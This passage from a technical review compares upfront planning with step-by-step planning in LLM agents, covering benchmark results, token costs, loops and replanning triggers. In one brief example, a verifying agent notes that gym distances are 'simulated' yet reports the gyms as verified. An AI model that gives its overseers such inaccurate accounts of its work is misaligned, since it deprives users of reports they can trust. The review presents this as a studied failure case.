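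Liu and colleagues also tested whether planning or execution matters more. They paired Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters as planner and executor on MATH, in all nine combinations. A larger executor raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that when people and GPT-4o failed while following weak plans, it was mostly because they carried out valid steps badly. The MATH result also suggests that a developer who wants to use a cheaper model for one of the two jobs should try it on planning first, at least for problems that involve no tools.

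Their own proposal lets the model pick a method for each question. A second call rates the model's confidence in the answer, and if the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method. On HotpotQA, this matched the best planner (65.3 against 65.5 in the same set of runs) with a quarter of the tokens, because it chose a single-call method for most questions. On the ten-answer writing task, where single calls do badly, it scored 55.7 against 64.1 for the graph planner. The model often rated poor single-call answers too highly to trigger another method.

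### A comparison that allows replanning

The study by Otani and colleagues comes closest to a fair test, because its upfront planner has tools and can replan when a call fails.

They used four models. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B are ordinary language models, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are reasoning models. The questions came from two kinds of source:

- **Knowledge bases.** 929 questions came from KQA Pro, with the 27 tools from the Google and Instagram example. Another 1,115 came from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, with seven tools for querying the much larger database Freebase.
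- **Wikipedia.** 1,000 tasks combined between one and five HotpotQA questions each. The agent had one tool that searched for the answer to a simple question and one that made comparisons. Both tools were themselves small agents running on GPT-4.1-mini.

Each planner saw ten worked examples chosen for their similarity to the question. It could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures. Otani and colleagues ran every combination three times and had a language model mark the answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first for upfront planning and then for interleaved planning.

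| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

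Upfront planning was more accurate in 11 of the 20 comparisons and interleaving in the other 9. The two designs were within 3 points of each other in 15 of the 20.

There were large exceptions in both directions. Interleaving raised Qwen3's score by 9.8 points on the combined HotpotQA tasks, but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's by 15.4 points on GrailQA and 17.2 on GraphQ. A developer using Qwen3 and one using Gemini-3-Flash could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with good evidence.

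#### Longer and wider plans

Interleaving is most likely to help on questions with many dependent steps, where an early mistake spoils everything after it. To test this, Otani and colleagues measured the depth and breadth of the correct plan for each question. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. *Breadth* is the total number of calls divided by the depth, or the average number of calls that can run side by side. The Google and Instagram plan has four calls and a depth of 3, so its breadth is 4/3.

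They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃s + β₄ds + β₅bs + controls

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and d and b are depth and breadth, measured in standard deviations from the average. The variable s is 1 for an interleaved agent and 0 for an upfront planner, so β₃ measures the difference between the designs on a question of average depth and breadth. β₄ will be positive if interleaving works better on long chains, and β₅ will be positive if it works better on wide plans.

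Greater depth significantly lowered accuracy in all 12 regressions, one for each model on each of three groups of questions, and greater breadth did so in 11. For GPT-4.1-mini on KQA Pro, the depth coefficient β₁ was −0.646, so one standard deviation of extra depth roughly halves the odds of success. A planner with an 80% chance of getting a question right would drop to about 68%.

But interleaving didn't reduce the effect. Of the 24 estimates of β₄ and β₅, 17 were too small to distinguish from zero. Six of the other seven were negative, which means the interleaved agent's accuracy fell more than the planner's as questions grew deeper or wider. The exception was Qwen3 on the wider KQA Pro questions.

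β₃ is significantly positive in three of the 12 regressions (Qwen3 on KQA Pro and HotpotQA, and GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA) and significantly negative in three others. The positive estimates conflict with Otani and colleagues' statement that they found no statistical evidence of an advantage for interleaving, but the results as a whole support their more careful conclusion that interleaving has no *consistent* advantage.

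Otani and colleagues don't explain why Qwen3 did so much better step by step on HotpotQA. The search tool there takes a question in plain English and returns a short answer, which can be wrong without counting as a failure. Only the interleaved agent could notice a wrong answer before making its next call. That would explain why interleaving also helped GPT-4.1-mini on these tasks, but not why neither reasoning model benefited.

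#### What the saving is worth

The interleaved agents used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as the upfront planners. The gap was widest on KQA Pro, where every call repeats the descriptions of 27 tools, and narrow on HotpotQA, which has only two tools.

Output tokens are a different matter. Otani and colleagues write that upfront planning also saves output for both reasoning models, because they reason once instead of at every step. Their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini, which wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as much when interleaving. Gemini-3-Flash wrote more as an upfront planner on all five sets, and so did the two ordinary models. (Gemini's counts are suspiciously low for a reasoning model, at 339 tokens for a whole KQA Pro question. They may leave out its hidden reasoning, in which case the claim could still be true.)

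An upfront planner writes more because each replan repeats the steps it hasn't reached yet. With Qwen3 on HotpotQA, the planner wrote 1,390 tokens per task and the interleaved agent wrote 305. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the totals in input-token equivalents are:

- Upfront: 23,911 + 5 × 1,390 = 30,861
- Interleaved: 33,917 + 5 × 305 = 35,442

The upfront planner uses 29% fewer input tokens than interleaving, and 13% fewer tokens when output is included. With interleaving, Qwen3 is 9.8 points more accurate and uses slightly fewer tokens per correct answer, about 57,600 compared with 59,700. Prompt caching would probably tilt the comparison further towards interleaving.

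At the other extreme, GPT-5-mini on KQA Pro uses the equivalent of 29,769 tokens with an upfront plan and 115,124, almost four times as many, without one. Accuracy is 1.1 points higher without the plan, a gain few people would consider worth the extra tokens.

#### Noisy tools

In the main experiment, the tools tolerated imprecise queries. If a planner queried "employees" and the knowledge base had "employee_counts", the tool looked for similar names and GPT-4.1-mini picked one that fitted. The HotpotQA search used the ten best matches. Otani and colleagues then turned off the name-matching and cut the search to a single result, which caused many more calls to return nothing.

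The figures below average the loss of accuracy over the five question sets, in percentage points.

| Model | Upfront | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5-mini | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3.6 | 9.6 |

The choice of design made almost no difference to how well three of the models performed, though individual results varied. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 6.7 points when it planned in full before acting and rose by 1.4 points when it planned step by step.

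Gemini-3-Flash lost more than twice as many points when planning step by step as when planning in full first. On HotpotQA, it lost 19.0 points step by step and 6.5 with a full plan. On GraphQ, it lost 17.8 points step by step and 7.8 with a full plan, which left the step-by-step agent about 27 points behind.

Unlike in the test where all of ReWOO's tools failed, a better-worded call could succeed here, so adapting could help. An upfront planner that was allowed to replan adapted about as well as an agent that checked every result. However, the noise produced empty results, which suit such a planner because they trigger a new plan.

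### Why interleaved agents repeat themselves

Gemini-3-Flash did badly partly because it kept repeating the same tool call. In one HotpotQA task, the agent had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and film producer. The search returned a page about Richard Schlesinger, along with an error and a suggestion to try a different question. The agent reworded its question twice and got the same error. It then sent the second rewording again, word for word, followed by the first.

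When the same model planned upfront, it got stuck on the same search. But each new plan had to cover the rest of the task, including the other director in the question, Barbara Albert. The model moved on to her, returned to Schlesinger with a more specific question, and finally planned to compare whatever it had found about the two.

Otani and colleagues counted the tasks in which an agent repeated a call with identical inputs. The table gives the percentages for the two reasoning models. The last column shows how many points of accuracy Gemini lost by interleaving in the main experiment.

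| Question set | GPT-5-mini, upfront | GPT-5-mini, interleaved | Gemini, upfront | Gemini, interleaved | Gemini's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| GrailQA | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 29.3 | 15.4 |
| WebQSP | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| GraphQ | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 17.2 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 6.3 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 45.5 | 2.6 |

On the four knowledge-base sets, Gemini lost more accuracy where it repeated itself more, which is good evidence that the loops caused the losses. This pattern does not hold on HotpotQA, where Gemini repeated itself in almost half the tasks but lost only 2.6 points, and GPT-5-mini repeated itself in 39.5% and lost 1.2. A likely reason is that these models can already answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, as Otani and colleagues point out, so wasted searches do less harm there than on Freebase, whose entries are harder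 to guess.

With noisy tools, Gemini's repeated-call rate on HotpotQA rose to 66.9% when interleaving and to 13.9% with a plan. In the main experiment, the two ordinary models rarely repeated a call under either design. Qwen3 repeated calls slightly less often when interleaving than with a plan on four of the five datasets.

Otani and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an upfront planner calls the model less often, so it has fewer chances to make a short-sighted retry. This can't explain much, because the repeats they describe follow failures, and both designs call the model after a failure. The second explanation is more convincing. An interleaved agent only has to produce one next action, and after a failed search the obvious choice is to search for the same thing again. A replanner has to plan every remaining step to the answer, which makes it reconsider the whole task.

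Another, simpler explanation for some of the difference in repeated calls could be the prompts. The two designs start with almost identical instructions, but when a call fails, the upfront planner gets an extra message with instructions to adjust the inputs or try other tools, and the rule "Do not repeat, modify, or reissue any executed step". The published prompts for the interleaved agent contain no such rule, although the search tool's error message does include a suggestion to try something different. Giving the interleaved agent the same rule would show whether the rule explains the difference. A developer whose agent keeps repeating calls could try that, or have the harness block identical calls, before changing the whole design.

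The prompt contained Gemini's earlier calls and results but may not have contained its earlier reasoning, which could also have caused the loops. At the fifth step of the Schlesinger run, Gemini writes that it is "now starting to investigate John Schlesinger", as though the first four steps had not happened. DeepTool's model also repeated its reasoning when the harness deleted its old thinking. If the same thing happened here, this harness partly caused the loops, and they would be rarer in one that keeps the model's reasoning.

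### What these questions leave out

Every task in the study has a fixed answer in a source that doesn't change while the agent works. The tools only read data, so a wrong call wastes a few tokens but does no other harm. The agent knows all its tools from the start, and the ten examples show it plans for similar questions. These conditions help both designs, but probably help the upfront planner more, since an example of a complete plan can serve almost as a template.

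The selection of HotpotQA questions matters too. Otani and colleagues kept a two-step question only if its first step leads to a single person or thing. They removed, for example, questions that start from all the players in a team, where the agent would have to check each player in turn. A plan made of placeholders can't do that. The filter had a sensible purpose, to give every question a clear plan for the regression, but it also removed a type of question on which upfront planning has a known weakness. Tasks with hidden or changing conditions, where that weakness is most serious, don't appear.

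The study also does not show what happens when an observation is wrong and nothing reports an error, except perhaps in the HotpotQA results for Qwen3. Its reasoning models are the smaller, cheaper ones from OpenAI and Google. The loops in particular seem to depend on the model, so a larger model could do better or worse.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Two more comparisons from 2026 had opposite results. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four non-reasoning language models 50 planning puzzles in plain English. A formal model of each puzzle determines whether every action is allowed and whether the goal has been reached. In the offline version, the language model reads the full description and writes a complete plan. In the online version, the agent acts one step at a time, and a single forbidden action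 ends the attempt.

The best offline combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the 40 solvable puzzles. The best online combination solved 40%, and every model did worse online than offline.

The online version isn't inherently harder. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent could always request the description, work out the whole plan and then carry it out, so it should do at least as well as an offline planner with the same model. The rule about forbidden actions doesn't favour offline planning either, because one forbidden step also invalidates an offline plan. The agents failed because they acted without checking the situation. In this environment an action returns only an acknowledgement, so an agent has to make a separate request to see the new situation. The agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it, and forbidden actions ended most of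 the failed attempts. Adding a memory of reflections or a critic didn't improve on plain ReAct.

This shows that working step by step has no value in itself. The benefit has to come from the observations, which these agents mostly went without. It isn't quite a test of interleaving as Otani and colleagues define it, because in their definition every result reaches the model automatically.

*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with newer models including Claude Opus 4.5, the step-by-step agent ReAct generally completed more requests correctly than Plan-and-Execute but used about 35% more input tokens. The benchmark is built from real requests to the Chinese map service Amap, such as a drive to Shanghai Disneyland that avoids tolls. Its tools return recorded responses, so every agent gets the same traffic and weather data.

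Part of the reason may be that, for these requests, the agent has to turn place names into exact locations before it can ask for a route. A search for a shopping centre can return the wrong branch, or one in another city, without raising an error. A planner that changes its plan only after an error would then calculate a route to the wrong place.

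## Tasks on which upfront plans break down

Upfront planning did well on the questions that Otani and colleagues chose, because a planner could work out the steps in advance. It does much worse when the right steps depend on something the planner can't know until the task is under way, such as where an object is, how a test will turn out, whether the thing the user wants exists, what will change during the task, or what a web page contains.

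### Finding a hidden object

Xu and colleagues illustrate a limitation of ReWOO with an ALFWorld task in which an agent has to find a vase in a room with 27 places to look and put it in a safe. The task description doesn't give the vase's location, so the Planner has to include a search of every place it might be. The plan is therefore as long as the longest search that an agent planning step by step might need.

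Suppose a room has 20 closed containers and the vase is equally likely to be in any of them. A fixed list needs 20 searches. An agent that stops when it finds the vase needs an average of

(1 + 2 + … + 20) / 20 = 10.5

This matters only if each search takes some effort. Twenty database lookups can run at the same time after a single model call, whereas a step-by-step agent would call the model about ten times. A robot has to travel to each container, so *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) measures effort by the distance travelled. In that system, a language model estimates how likely the object is to be in each unexplored container. The robot searches one container and plans again if the object isn't there.

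Part of the loss comes from writing the plan as a list. The model could instead write a program that opened one container after another and stopped when it found the vase. The model would write the program only once, and the search would also take 10.5 searches on average. But the program would keep to its original order, while an agent that found a drawer full of cutlery might leave the other kitchen drawers until last.

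The planner also needs information about which places exist. In one task in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), the agent looks for a coin in a building without information about the layout, which doors are open or where the coin is. A planner can't list rooms it hasn't observed. It could write a general procedure for exploring buildings, but very little of it would be specific to this building.

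An agent can also guess the facts it hasn't observed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes conservative methods, which plan using only what the agent has observed, from aggressive ones, which assume the missing facts and write the whole plan. The model may also receive probabilities, such as an 86% chance that room 2 is directly east of room 1. A route that relied on five independent guesses, each with an 86% chance of being right, would be right 47% of the time. A wrong guess leads to a rejected move, but the agent gets several rounds of planning and can make a new plan.

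A single observation can give a planner the information it needs. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 115 household tasks with hidden features, such as an object's location. One observation raised the success rates of four planning methods to 80.0%, 93.0%, 96.5% and 100%. The test deliberately made every hidden feature as uncertain as possible. In a real house, where vases tend to be on shelves, the planner would start with better guesses, so the observation would probably help less.

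The planner can also leave the search out of the plan by writing a step such as "find a vase" and letting the executor do the looking. *ADaPT* (2023) reports strong results on ALFWorld for a system that planned first, once it had an executor that could handle more complex steps.

### Choosing the next step from a result

In the search for the vase, the next step after every empty container is to open another one, whereas in debugging the next step can depend on each result. A programmer who runs a failing test needs the error message to decide whether to open the configuration file, check the database or read the function under test, so an upfront plan can't use a placeholder for that choice.

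A plan can include branches for different results, but the number of routes multiplies with each decision. If a repair takes five decisions and each depends on a result with three plausible explanations, the planner has to prepare for 3⁵ = 243 routes, though the agent will follow only one.

An agent that reads each result doesn't have to prepare for the other 242 routes, but it can still take the wrong one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared only much later. This delay limits how much step-by-step feedback helps with debugging, because an agent may edit several files after a wrong diagnosis before any result reveals the mistake.

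### When a result should change the goal

Suppose a user asks when Google bought Instagram. Google never did; Facebook, now called Meta, bought Instagram in 2012. An agent with an upfront plan might search for the purchase and then use the LLM tool to extract the date. Both calls would run without error, but the agent could answer with the date of Facebook's purchase.

A request for something that doesn't exist can go wrong in the same way. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) give their planner an example plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt: search for "red t-shirt", filter by low price and select the top result. If the shop has no red T-shirts, the top result might be a blue one. The third step would select it without causing an error, so a harness that replans only after an error would not replan.

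Even when an agent reads the results, it may not notice that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of language model agents, most of which were answering questions. In 68 of the runs, evidence against the agents' mistaken belief or action appeared before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

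The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. Some teams worked on the wrong question from the start because the agent managing them had garbled the original question or substituted another.

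Many of these mistakes have nothing to do with false premises, so the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues also studied only failed runs, which can't show how often agents notice a contradiction and change course. A language model labelled the runs, and the study doesn't measure how closely human annotators would agree with its labels.

### When the environment changes

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated kitchen where they prepare sandwiches, burgers and soup. In the synchronous version, any ingredient that needs cooking is already cooked, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. In the asynchronous version, a patty takes time to cook and a pot takes time to fill, so an efficient agent puts the patty on the stove first and cuts the lettuce while the patty cooks.

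The upfront planner gets the full starting state and writes the whole plan, estimating the state of the kitchen after each action. ReAct gets the actual state after each action. Both must finish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. Li, Yan and Mortazavi later ran both designs on newer models in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and its first two rows are from the original study.

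| Model | Synchronous, full plan | Synchronous, ReAct | Asynchronous, full plan | Asynchronous, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 47 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 74 | 0 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 53 | 0 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 92 | 4 | 60 |

ReAct did far better than the full plan with four of the five models. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash. As a ReAct agent, it kept trying to make the dish from the worked example.

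Full plans seem to fail here mainly because the planner has to keep track of the kitchen's state over dozens of imagined actions. ReAct doesn't have to, because the simulator reports the real state at each step. Changes in the kitchen can't explain most of the gap, since full plans already fail in the synchronous kitchen, where nothing changes by itself and everything is visible. Even in the asynchronous kitchen, each delay has a fixed length, so a planner given the delays could schedule around them.

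The drop from the synchronous to the asynchronous scores is not due to timing alone. The shortest solutions take 10 to 63 steps in the synchronous kitchen and 19 to 82 in the asynchronous one, which also uses stoves, fryers and sinks. With GPT-4o, 53.4% of ReAct's asynchronous failures came from breaking the rule that a station can hold only one item at a time.

The newer comparison has a further bias against full plans. Li and colleagues limited each model call to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning. ReAct could use up to 4,096 tokens at every step, while an upfront planner presumably had to fit all its reasoning and the whole plan into one call. This may be why DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, completed only 2% of the synchronous tasks with a full plan.

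Testing how agents handle unpredictable change would require random events or other cooks in the kitchen. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues added randomness to the synchronous version and found that agents struggled to recover from failures even there. They left tasks with several cooks for later work. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) similarly points out that research on agents with incomplete information typically assumes that the rules of the environment are known or don't change.

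### Planning for pages the agent hasn't seen

An agent that plans from a website's homepage has to guess what the other pages contain. Aghzal and colleagues measured how much this matters by separating planning, execution and replanning on 104 tasks on live websites. In their system, a model first writes a list of subgoals, such as opening the deals section. For each subgoal, it chooses one action at a time from the current page, and another model call checks whether the subgoal has been met. If a subgoal keeps failing, the model can replan once, either continuing from the last successful subgoal or starting again.

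To test execution separately, the researchers gave the models subgoals based on expert annotations of each task. With these plans, GPT-5 nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. The models were all small and cheap, and some of the human plans may have been out of date because the websites were live. Even so, poor planning by the models can't explain most of the failures in this test.

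The model saw the page after every action, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these failures either. GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page 34.2% of the time. When it tried to go straight to a web address, the address didn't lead to a page 32.0% of the time.

In one example, the agent had to find the deals at Great Escape, an amusement park run by Six Flags. The plan correctly included a step for selecting the park. The agent opened the menu of parks but failed three times to select Great Escape, and it had found no deals when the run ended.

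The quality of the plan still mattered. GPT-5 nano's plans in plain English averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 in the human plans, and worked less well. Many of the extra steps were guesses about the site. To find a large men's winter coat on clearance, the model planned to open the men's section, then the coats section, then filter by size, clearance and winter wear. It also planned to loosen the filters if nothing suitable came up. Plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, were shorter and worked almost as well as the human ones.

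One round of replanning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's success rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The new plans worked better even though they were less like the human plans. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plain-English plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that a plan becomes easier to carry out once the model has explored the site.

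I'd put less weight on the falling match with human plans.

The share of missing steps in the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This may be because the replanning prompt included an instruction to list only the remaining steps if the model kept the old plan, so completed steps could count as missing.

### How small assumptions add up

A plan can also fail because it contains many assumptions, even if each one is reasonable. Suppose each of 20 steps relies on an expectation that holds 95% of the time, such as a page still having the same menu. If the expectations are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

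0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so 64% of runs will meet at least one surprise. At 99% per step, all 20 hold in 82% of runs. For a 90% chance that the whole plan holds, each expectation has to be about 99.5% reliable.

A plan's assumptions are rarely independent in practice. A redesigned website can break ten steps at once, so surprises cluster in fewer runs and more runs have none. Success also depends on more than the number of steps. In the synchronous kitchen, GPT-4o's full plans succeeded in 40% of attempts at one ten-step task, 10% at another, and 30% at a 24-step task. These figures are rough because each task had only ten attempts, but they don't suggest a fixed error rate per step.

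Several features of a plan or its tools can improve the odds:

- **Placeholders** mean that the planner doesn't have to guess the results themselves.
- **Tolerant tools** accept near misses in a query. If they rescue half of the wrong guesses, a 95% step becomes a 97.5% step, and the chance that 20 steps all work rises from 36% to 60%.
- **Conditional plans** include a fallback for problems the planner can foresee. The plain-English plan for Great Escape told the agent to try the ticket pages if it found no deals section. ProgPrompt and AdaPlanner, two systems that *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* describes, write their plans in programming languages, which can express such branches.
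- **A final model call**, like ReWOO's Solver, can make up for some errors. It could point out that Google never bought Instagram, for example, but it can't put a vase in a safe if the plan never found one.

Recovery also raises the success rate. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five failed assumptions, each step effectively works 99% of the time, and 82% of 20-step runs succeed. With a 5% chance of a failed assumption at each step, a 20-step plan contains one on average, so the agent would need to replan about once per task.

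### Missing knowledge or no recovery

A full plan with no replanning can fail because the planner lacked information or because the agent couldn't recover from a mistake. Separating these causes requires comparing three agents: one that follows a fixed plan, one that can replan after a failure, and one that chooses each step as it goes. The performance gap between the first two measures the value of recovery, and the gap between the last two measures the value of reading results that don't trigger a new plan.

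Robotouille compares only the first and third agents. In the synchronous kitchen, ReAct leads by 33 to 67 points with every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the planner there has all the facts about the starting state. A planner that could replan after a rejected action might close much of that gap. Otani and colleagues compared the second and third agents, and on their data tasks the planner that could replan did about as well as the other agent.

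Recovery is less efficient when the missing fact is an object's location. If the harness treats each empty container as a failure, the planner writes a new plan after every search, so it calls the model as often as an interleaved agent does and writes more each time. When a premise is false, recovery may never begin, because every tool call succeeds. The web tasks fall between these cases, since a failed attempt can teach the model how the site works and improve its next plan.

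### Where step-by-step agents also fail

Although ReAct led in the kitchen, with GPT-4o it still failed 89% of the asynchronous tasks, and in more than half of those failures it made little or no progress towards the goal. When it was given more detail about the kitchen's rules, its success rate on three of the tasks rose from 30% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the synchronous kitchen, 64.1% of its failures came from misunderstanding the goal, such as when it used an ingredient without cutting it.

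The tight step limit doesn't fully explain these failures. *ReCAP* (2025) allowed GPT-4o four times the minimum number of steps. On one synchronous task, ReAct and full plans with chain-of-thought each succeeded in 30% of attempts. On another, ReAct succeeded in 60%, while an agent that acted without writing any thoughts succeeded in 90%. Each percentage is based on only ten attempts.

Hidden objects also cause trouble for upfront plans. On ALFWorld, Li and colleagues left out the full-plan baseline because it could not handle the game without feedback. But ReAct completed only 61% of the tasks with Qwen3-235B, and they report no score for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash because syntax errors and loops made ReAct fail. In the WebShop simulation, *ADaPT* reports success rates of 20.0% to 27.5% for ReAct and 42.5% to 47.5% for its own method, which breaks a step into smaller ones when the agent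 can't carry it out.

One cause of failure is short-sightedness. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that an agent that picks the best-looking action at each step makes early commitments it can't undo, and can end up arbitrarily far from the best result. Looking just one step ahead avoids some traps that no purely step-by-step strategy can avoid.

Another cause is the way the agent stores what it has seen. Li and colleagues' agent, GiG, also chooses one action at a time, but it reads a compact map of the objects and their positions instead of a growing history. It also warns the model when the agent returns to an earlier state. With Qwen3-235B, GiG completed 72% of the asynchronous kitchen tasks, compared with ReAct's 31%. This comparison favors GiG because, in the kitchen, it shows the model the exact result of each possible next action. GiG completed 97% of the ALFWorld tasks without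 this help.

The map also protected GiG from faulty observations. When Li and colleagues randomly added or removed items in the agent's observations every five steps, ReAct's score in the synchronous kitchen fell from 74% to 62%, while GiG's stayed at 93%. In ReAct, a false observation stays in the history alongside the correct ones.

An agent can also ignore accurate observations. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it never acted on them.

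## When an agent should replan

An agent may read an observation without acting on it, and an agent that follows a plan may not read the observation at all. Such an agent needs a *replanning trigger*, the rule or signal that determines when the harness prompts the model for a new plan. A trigger can fail to fire when a plan has stopped working, or fire when the plan still works.

To compare the main triggers, suppose Find(Instagram) returns a film of the same name without an error in the question about Google and Instagram's parent company.

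| Trigger | When the model makes a new plan | What happens with the film |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | After each call | The model sees the film's entry before the next call and may notice the mistake |
| Every k steps | After every k calls | The model sees the entry up to k − 1 calls late |
| Error | When a call fails | The model sees the entry only if a later call fails |
| Surprise | When a result conflicts with a prediction | The harness catches the mistake if the prediction specified a company |
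| The model's own decision | When the model chooses to | The model catches the mistake if it reads the entry and recognises the problem |

### Weighing a new plan against its cost

According to Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, an agent should replan when the reward it expects to gain exceeds the cost of the new plan. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which contains the latest observation, the history and the current plan pₜ₋₁. Let V(cₜ, p) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it follows plan p. The expected gain from a new plan pₜ, which they call the *planning advantage*, is

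A = E[V(cₜ, pₜ) − V(cₜ, pₜ₋₁)]

where E means the average over the plans the model might write. The agent should replan if

A > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The three costs are in the same units as the reward:

- **C_tokens** is the cost of writing the plan, which is its length in tokens multiplied by a price per token.
- **C_latency** is the cost of the time the agent spends planning. It is zero in a game that waits for the player's move, but not for a moving robot.
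- **C_noise** is the cost of instability. It equals k × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. An agent that keeps adopting mediocre plans changes direction too often and undoes its own work.

The old plan usually becomes less useful as the agent acts and the world changes, a process Paglieri and colleagues call *plan drift*. Detailed plans drift faster than general ones, and a surprising observation can make a plan useless at once. The framework also implies that an agent should be more willing to reconsider its plan before an action it can't undo. In the ReWOO run that sent an email to an incomplete address, a check just before sending would have been far more useful than one before another search.

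An agent can't calculate A during a task, because it would have to know how both plans would turn out. In practice, every trigger is a low-compute guess about when A is large.

### Planning at fixed intervals

The simplest rule is to replan after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what happens during them. Paglieri and colleagues tested several such intervals with Llama 3.3 70B in two environments, with 100 runs in each. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. In the graph-search task, the agent moves between connected points towards a target but sees only the points near it, so it often runs into dead ends.

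The table gives the results for Crafter.

| When the agent plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps earned more reward than planning at every step or never planning. Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and earned almost the same reward. The reward doesn't penalize token use, so planning more often than every four steps must have harmed the agent's play.

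In the graph-search task, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. It seems to have kept changing its plan. The agent that never planned also went back and forth a lot, presumably because it had no plan to follow.

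A small calculation shows why the best interval can lie in between. Suppose each new plan costs c, in tokens or lost direction, and a plan loses λ in value with each step it ages. If the agent plans every k steps, the average loss per step is

c/k + λ(k − 1)/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c/λ). With c = 8 and λ = 1, the loss is 8 if the agent plans at every step, 3.5 if it plans every 4 steps and 8 again if it plans every 16. The best interval gets longer when plans are expensive and shorter when the environment changes quickly.

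Paglieri and colleagues call this middle range a "Goldilocks" zone and report that it appears across models and environments, but their evidence is weaker for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on graph search the more it planned, and did best with no plan or a single plan at the start. They suggest the task is too easy for that model to need plans. In Crafter, planning at every step hurt Gemini partly because the model confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more often.

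Unlike ReWOO, the agent in these experiments reads the latest observation and chooses one action at every step, even when it never plans. They therefore test how often an agent should write a plan, but provide little evidence about the danger of acting without reading observations.

Replanning at a fixed interval also suits only situations that change at a steady rate. If nothing happens for 20 steps and then a monster appears, an agent that plans every four steps makes several useless plans and may still react three steps late.

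### Waiting for an error

An error trigger adds no overhead until a call fails. Otani and colleagues used this trigger in their upfront planner, and it works well when an attribute is misspelt or a search returns nothing.

But the trigger misses wrong results in a valid format, such as the film in the example or a flight booked for the wrong day. These silent failures add up over a long plan, even if the agent repairs every failure that causes an error.

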